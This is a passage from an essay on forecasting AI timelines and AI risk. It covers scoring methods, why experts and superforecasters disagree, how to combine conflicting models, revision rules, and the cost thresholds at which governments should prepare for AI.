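The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that future forecasters can copy the medians now that they are public. Estimates might then converge without anyone having learned anything. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock defend such methods by arguing that even a modest gain in knowledge, useful only for planning one to five years ahead, could save many lives. That may be a good reason to try the methods, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate.

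Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec devised in 2004, rewards people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose a hundred AI researchers say whether they expect AI to be able to do their job by 2035, and also predict how many of the others will say yes. If 30% say yes but the average prediction was 15%, each yes scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and each no scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. Good predictions are rewarded separately. The method works because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect it to be, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Frank and others in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But an honest researcher can still be mistaken, and the method depends on assumptions about what participants believe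 about one another.

Self-resolving markets let forecasters learn from each other. In the version that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed in 2023, people state their probabilities one after another, and each can see all the earlier answers. After each answer, the market has some chance of closing. It then pays most participants according to how close they were to the final answer, because the last person has seen the most information. A lone dissenter with a good argument does better here than under reciprocal scoring, since she can profit by changing the minds of those who come later. If she fails to persuade them, she loses money even if she is right. The final answer is still only an opinion, so this method cannot correct a mistake that nobody in the market notices.

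### Finding out why people disagree

Two people can give the same probability for opposite reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave an 18% chance that North Korea would have nuclear weapons by 2007. One thought the regime had only a 20% chance of surviving, but a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving, but only a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it did. Once it was clear that the regime would survive, the first person's forecast should have risen to 90% and the second's to 20%. Asking both about the regime's survival would have revealed this large disagreement earlier.

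A conditional tree is a systematic way to find such questions. Researchers ask people which earlier events would most change their minds about a distant one, how likely each event is, and what they would believe afterwards. The best questions are about events that are reasonably likely and would change people's minds a lot. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 AI experts and superforecasters and collected 75 questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then judged those due by 2030 to be about nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. "Informative" here means how much they expected the answers to change their minds, which people may be poor at predicting.

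Conditional forecasts can also reveal that a person's probabilities are inconsistent. Hickman gives the example of someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a million, puts a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. The chance that the attack happens and extinction follows is then 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's overall estimate of extinction from AI.

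The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) tried to find out why the two camps disagree. It brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They discussed the issue at length and looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring them closer together. Neither group changed its forecast much. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

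Hickman, who used to work at the institute, says that much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview. The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or wellbeing. Much of the dispute over 2100 may therefore be about timing. The project later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

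*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation. In its survey of AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about a catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but worried people also have more reason to learn about it. The survey cannot separate these two effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the same pattern if the AI safety community were an echo chamber.

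Some disagreements about AI are easier to resolve. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

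The participants then forecast again, assuming that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%. So the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would reach that level, and much less about how it would then affect the speed of research. Assuming a high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, changed the forecasts little because many participants already expected one.

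The groups disagreed about the effects on society. They considered four extreme events, including a disaster as bad as Covid and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed that progress became three or ten times as fast. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the superforecasters' medians started so low that doubling them would add less than half a percentage point.

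Part of the gap may come from how people understood the question. Most experts took a threefold speedup to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. Many superforecasters also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such extreme events. The pilot had only eighteen participants, so another sample could easily have produced different medians. Still, it suggests that better measurements of AI research could lead forecasters to agree more about the pace of progress without reducing their disagreement about its consequences.

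### Forecasts that change the outcome

Conditional questions are also useful because people respond to forecasts. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% with a huge research programme and 10% without it, and investors will fund the programme only if forecasters put the chance above 30%. A published forecast of 60% would be correct because the investors would then fund the programme, and a forecast of 10% would be correct because they would not. The forecasters therefore influence the outcome they are predicting, but the two conditional forecasts are correct whichever number they publish.

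Publishing a warning can instead make it wrong. Suppose a government will act if forecasters put the chance of an AI disaster above 10%, and its action would cut the chance from 30% to 5%. Publishing a forecast of 30% would lower the chance to 5%, while publishing 5% would leave it at 30%, so no published number would be correct. If the government responded gradually, cutting the risk by one percentage point for every two points forecast, a published forecast of 20% would lower the risk from 30% to 20% and be correct.

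Scores become misleading when forecasts can influence the outcome. If forecasters publish a 30% chance of disaster, the government acts and no disaster follows, their Brier score is 0.09. Someone who said 1% gets a better score, close to zero, even though the 30% forecast may have helped prevent the disaster.

Forecasters can avoid this by publishing both numbers, 30% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for much the same reason. Officials who know only that an event has a 20% chance know little about whether a particular decision would change that chance.

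Conditional questions need careful wording. Karger and colleagues use the example of asking how many people will die of Covid if a government requires masks. Governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives could still predict more deaths with the requirement than without it. Similarly, a strict AI law might be most likely after a frightening accident, so forecasters could associate the law with greater danger even if it would make people safer. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

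"Does nothing" is harder to define for AI. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with an asteroid heading for Earth. If people were certain to deflect the asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but they would still need to deflect it. It is easy to imagine an asteroid arriving without any human action, but there is no equivalent case for AI, because people build the systems, and companies make them more controllable anyway in order to sell them. Forecasters can still compare two specific policies, such as requiring a safety review before a company trains its next model and leaving the decision to the company. The reader therefore went too far in concluding that probabilities of AI catastrophe are entirely useless.

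## How wide a forecast should be, and what can be decided on it

An official choosing between two AI policies will usually have several conflicting forecasts. Combining them is usually better than acting on the most convincing one and ignoring any useful information in the others, though the combined forecast will often be wider than any single one.

### Combining models that disagree

Suppose three models of AI development give an 80%, a 40% and a 10% chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2030. A forecaster thinks that one of them is right and gives them weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which are the probabilities that each is the right one. The combined chance is:

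0.3 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 43%

The models also give chances of 60%, 15% and 2% that superhuman AI will arrive by the end of 2027. If it has not arrived by then, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by its chance of non-arrival (40%, 85% and 98%) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | Fast model | Middle model | Slow model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight now | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
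| Chance by end of 2027 | 60% | 15% | 2% | 25% |
| Chance by end of 2030 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 43% |
| Weight if 2027 ends without it | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.39 | |
| Chance by end of 2030, seen from then | 50% | 29% | 8% | 24% |

The chance fell from 43% to 24% for two reasons. The fast model put most of its probability on a period that has now passed, which would lower the chance to 29% even with the old weights. The other five points come from giving the fast model less weight.

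The weights are a matter of judgement, and they affect the result a great deal. Weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would give 57% at the start, and the reverse order would give 29%. The forecaster should also keep some weight for the possibility that all three models are wrong. Reserving a tenth of the total for this would keep the 43% forecast between 39% and 49%. The reserve matters much more when the models agree on an extreme figure. If all three gave 1%, and the forecaster would say 30% without them, the combined chance would be 3.9%, almost four times the models' figure.

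A weighted average is correct when only one of the models can be right, but it can be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each learns a separate fact that raises the probability to 80%. Their average is 80%, but someone who knew both facts would say 94%, because each fact multiplies the odds by four. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that an average of well-calibrated forecasts can be badly calibrated. For AI timelines the problem is probably modest, since forecasters mostly read the same evidence.

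Toby Ord argues in a Forethought essay that lasting disagreement among experts means everyone should have a broad distribution. Someone who keeps to a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people who disagree are closer to the truth. He suggests that simply mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be reasonable. His argument doesn't require equal weights, and a forecaster with a better record deserves more. But short-range accuracy has so far given little reason to favor one camp over another, so there is little basis for making the weights very unequal.

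### Doubt within experts and disagreement between them

A combined forecast can be wide because each expert is unsure, or because the experts are sure of different things. Statisticians separate the two with the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030 and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the two forecasts are weighted equally, the variance of the combined forecast is the average of their variances, 100, plus the variance between their central estimates, also 100. The total of 200 gives a standard deviation of about 14 points.

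The proportions were almost the same for LEAP's experts. Across all the questions on which they could express uncertainty, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. Since the square root of 0.49 is 0.7, a typical expert's range is about 70% as wide as the panel's. Anyone who adopts one expert's forecast, even with its error bars, therefore leaves out much of what other experts believe.

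As forecasts reach further ahead, disagreement between experts accounts for more of the total uncertainty. When the panel forecast the share of American work hours that AI assists, the standard deviation was 5.7 points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. The proportion of the variance due to the experts' own doubt fell from 65% to 53%. From 2025 to 2030, individual doubt grew about 3.5-fold and disagreement about 4.5-fold. The experts knew that 2030 was harder to predict than 2025, but they seem to have underestimated how much harder it would look once their answers were compared.

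Among members of the public, each person's own uncertainty explained only 37% of the variation, so they disagreed with one another more, relative to how unsure each of them was. They may each have been overconfident, or they may have had less information in common.

These proportions come from questions on topics such as test scores and adoption, and may not hold for the arrival of AGI. The organisers also asked for only three points on each person's range and fitted a curve through them, so the extremes depend on the choice of curve. Many individual forecasters already say they are very uncertain about when AGI will arrive. Ord points out that every estimate in a 2023 summary by Epoch AI had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

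### What revisions reveal

A coherent forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In the invented case, superhuman AI has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and a 75% chance of not arriving by then, which would lower it to 24%. The weighted average is 43%, the same as today's forecast.

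The forecaster will therefore probably revise their probability downwards, which is reasonable because a less likely but much larger upward revision balances it. For the same reason, a coherent forecaster can expect their median date to move a little later in most years. The rule that a forecast should not drift on average applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, not to the median date.

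The same rule limits how much anyone can expect their forecast to change. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If someone now at 2% thought they had a 60% chance of later being at 20%, that possibility alone would justify 12% today. A sceptic who gives superhuman AI a 2% chance by 2030, but suspects that the next two or three models will change their mind, should already give a higher probability.

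Carlsmith adds that people should generally expect to move towards the truth as evidence comes in. People who think an event is unlikely should expect to become more confident that it won't happen. If they instead keep finding it more likely, something was probably wrong with their starting point. This counts against the forecasters of the early 2020s. According to Ord, Metaculus's average expected wait for AGI fell over five years from about fifty years to about five. One large correction could be a response to surprising news, but a long series of corrections in the same direction suggests that forecasters kept responding too little.

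By 2025, the direction of forecast revisions was less predictable. That year, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates two to four years later, and Sarma and colleagues note that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was saying AGI was a decade away. Dates then moved earlier again. The table shows Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates for the automated coder, the first milestone in their model.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
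|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The last change is probably smaller than it looks, because by then the group had begun to assume that nobody would slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues described their August dates as only slightly earlier. In November they changed their forecast again, to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

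Forecasters can reasonably change direction, and would be easier to criticise if they could only ever move one way. Their reasons for moving matter more. AI Futures Project gave several for the April revision. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which is an ordinary update on a measurement. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift. It is harder to defend, because the same model's score was already part of the trend and he may have counted its performance twice. But he may also have learned something from the model's work that the score didn't reflect.

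The size of a revision should be compared with the width of the earlier forecast. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AGI ran from 2027 to beyond 2050, so a shift of a year and a half in his median is small. A forecaster who had given a range of 2029 to 2031 and then moved to 2028 would have shown overconfidence. A model also shows overconfidence if it gives a probability of less than 4% to something its authors come to believe three months later, though one such surprise is to be expected in a large enough set of predictions.

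Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, also give a general test of whether someone changes their beliefs too much. They showed that a coherent person's beliefs must move, on average, by the same amount as their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. Starting from 50%, a coherent forecaster's movement should therefore average no more than 0.25 over the whole life of the question. Someone who goes from 50% to 30%, 70%, 30% and back to 70% has already moved by 0.52 and is hardly more certain than before. One such record could be due to news that happened to point in different directions, but a group that regularly produces them is overreacting. The test requires repeated probabilities for a fixed date, so AI forecasters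 have a good reason to publish those alongside their medians.

Forecasters can also update too late. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were among those who publicly expected very rapid progress. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but complained that many people should have made it months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace. He also worried that some were now overreacting. His complaint is partly fair, but an outside assessment that agrees with the companies is new evidence even for someone who had read all their announcements.

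When a forecast date passes without the event, how much trust the forecaster loses should depend on how likely they said the event was by then. In the invented case, the fast model gave 60% to arrival by the end of 2027 and loses almost half its weight. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example in which little trust should be lost. On one theory, each new weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% risk of nuclear escalation, and on the other it carries none. Someone who starts by giving each theory 50% should still give the first 48.5% after three deliveries without a nuclear attack. Warnings about AI are often of this kind, so a few false alarms should do little to discredit them.

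### What follows from not knowing

Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the argument that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. He says people applied this argument to AI timelines for years, reasoning that since nobody knew when AGI would come, it must be far off.

Alexander was mainly criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, and that existential risk from AI was a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future. Alexander replied that listing many possibilities does not make each of them improbable, because the list can be divided in any number of ways. The same problem arises with dates. Treating each decade of the next century as equally likely gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten years, while treating "the next ten years" and "later" as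 equally likely gives it 50%.

Alexander's own suggestion, to give 50% to any statement one is totally uncertain about, cannot work for dates either. A person who gave 50% to arrival by 2030, by 2040 and by 2050 would be giving AGI no chance of arriving between 2030 and 2050. Inferring from ignorance that AGI is near is the same mistake as inferring that it is far away.

More uncertainty spreads a forecast out, which can make an early arrival more or less likely depending on where the forecast was centred. The figures below assume that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

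| Median wait | 80% range | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5 to 6 years | 83% |
| 3 years | 7 months to 15 years | 66% |
| 20 years | 10 to 40 years | 0.5% |
| 20 years | 4 to 100 years | 13% |

Realising how uncertain their forecast is should make someone who expects AGI in three years less confident that it will arrive within five, but it should make someone who expects AGI in twenty years think arrival within five more likely. A sceptic who argues that technology is unpredictable therefore cannot also treat arrival by 2031 as practically impossible.

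*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* describes an invented conversation in which Alice thinks catastrophe is likely and Bob tells her to lower her estimate because people are bad at predicting the future. The essay argues that they disagree about what happens by default, not about how predictable the future is. The same point applies to timelines. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 95% chance of AGI by 2030, and their fallback without the model is 20%. If they have a 30% doubt about the model, their forecast should fall to 73%. A second forecaster with the same doubt and the same fallback, but a model that gives 2%, should go up to 7%. Allowing for doubt moves both forecasts towards the fallback, so the argument has to be about what the fallback should be. Base rates are one source for it, but using them requires choosing a reference class, which is difficult.

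### The probability at which preparation pays

Many decisions don't need an exact forecast. Suppose a preparation costs C and would avert a loss of L if superhuman AI arrived by 2030. If the chance of that is p, the preparation averts pL on average, so it pays when pL is greater than C, or:

p > C/L

A plan that costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of losses from a disaster is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 5%. L counts only the losses the plan would prevent. If the disaster would cost $100 billion and the plan would prevent a fifth of that, L is $20 billion.

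All three models in the invented case give more than 5% for 2030, so a government with a 5% threshold for acting could act without deciding which model is right. At a threshold of 30%, the choice of model would matter, because the combined forecast is above 30% now but would fall below it after an uneventful 2027. Waiting for new evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision and the delay wouldn't do too much harm. In this case, there is a 25% chance that superhuman AI would arrive during the wait.

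The formula changes if the preparation also does some good, or some harm, when AI does not arrive in time. Call that benefit B, which may be negative. The threshold becomes:

p > (C − B)/(L − B)

The figures in the next table are invented, in billions of dollars, and each policy costs 1.

| Policy | Benefit if AI arrives by 2030 | Benefit if it doesn't | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory for testing AI systems | 20 | 0.8 | 1% |
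| Emergency plan with no other use | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| Rule that also holds back useful products | 20 | −3 | 17% |

If B were larger than C, the policy would pay whatever the date, and no one would need a forecast to justify it.

People disagree about B at least as much as they disagree about p. Sarma and colleagues describe the risks of both waiting and regulating too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and everyone will see who failed. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for expertise and testing that it can still use. But premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source development and restrict AI tools that people use for defence. It may also stop research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. These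 harms are spread out and slow to appear, so officials can easily overlook them.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that if the possible loss is large enough, this reasoning can justify almost any precaution. If L is a million times C, the threshold is one in a million, and no current method can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. Asking how much to spend is more useful than asking whether to spend. Suppose the first $1 billion spent averts $20 billion in losses, the second averts $5 billion and the third averts $1 billion. With a 43% chance of arrival, only the first two are worth paying for. The same is true at 24%, so the large early revision from 43% to 24% would leave the budget unchanged. At 10%, only the first is worth paying for.

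### Plans that depend on dates and plans that don't

Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend that governments use forecasts as a source of scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They distinguish policies that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives, such as building technical expertise within government and the ability to test AI systems, from those that make sense only on some timelines. For example, strict safety rules in the near term make sense if it arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense if it arrives late.

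Ord gives a sharper example of the second kind in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin. There is no point in trying to build a European alternative to the American companies if transformative AI is two years away, but doing so could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away.

Scenario planners still need probabilities. Governments face far more plausible, frightening scenarios than they can prepare for, so they have to rank them. RAND also advises security agencies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, which is itself a choice about dates.

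The case for avoiding dates altogether is that governments can base rules on capabilities instead. A rule that any model able to help design a dangerous pathogen must pass certain tests before release imposes little burden until such a model exists, and applies from that day whether it comes in 2027 or 2047. Legislators don't have to agree on timelines to pass it. The rule can also stay in place if forecasts change, while a law passed because of a predicted date may lose support when that date goes by. Sarma and colleagues accept much of this. They want security policy to be based on demonstrated capabilities, research support to continue whatever the timeline, and help for workers to be based on observed effects on jobs.

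But preparation takes time, so dates still matter. Somebody has to train the inspectors who will run the tests. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government cannot wait for mass unemployment before creating benefits and retraining schemes, because these take years of legislative and administrative work. They also concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready.

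They propose that governments revise any plan that assumes a long timeline if AI systems become able to complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They caution against automatic "trip wires", partly because AI has already passed professional exams and other remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. That history could equally support a firmer commitment, since officials evidently tend to ignore thresholds when they are free to do so. A reasonable compromise would be a trigger that requires a government to hold a review by a set date but leaves the outcome open.

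A trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose passing a law takes two years, and a country wants it in force by the time AI can do a month of software work, about 167 hours, with an 80% success rate. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow 64-fold in two years, so the process should start when the horizon is 2.6 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview passed 2.6 hours in May 2026. If horizons double every seven months, the process should start at about 15 hours. Even a policy based purely on capabilities therefore depends on a forecast of how fast they will grow. RAND's second trigger, the share of research that AI has automated, is also difficult to use because only the companies can measure it well.

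Individuals face the same choice with their own work. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks a person's best option, if it takes five to ten years to produce results, will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Mowshowitz expects AI much sooner but reaches a compatible conclusion, that a good plan needs no more time than 2027 allows and has a fallback in case the crucial events come later.

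Few projects could pass both of Ord's tests, so he recommends that people specialise and that the community as a whole cover the range. One commenter on Forethought's essay accepts the broad distribution but argues that most people should still work on short timelines, because such work generally does little harm if AI arrives late. Another doubts this, citing AI companies that say AGI may be near, conclude that a responsible company should be at the frontier, and then push the frontier forward.
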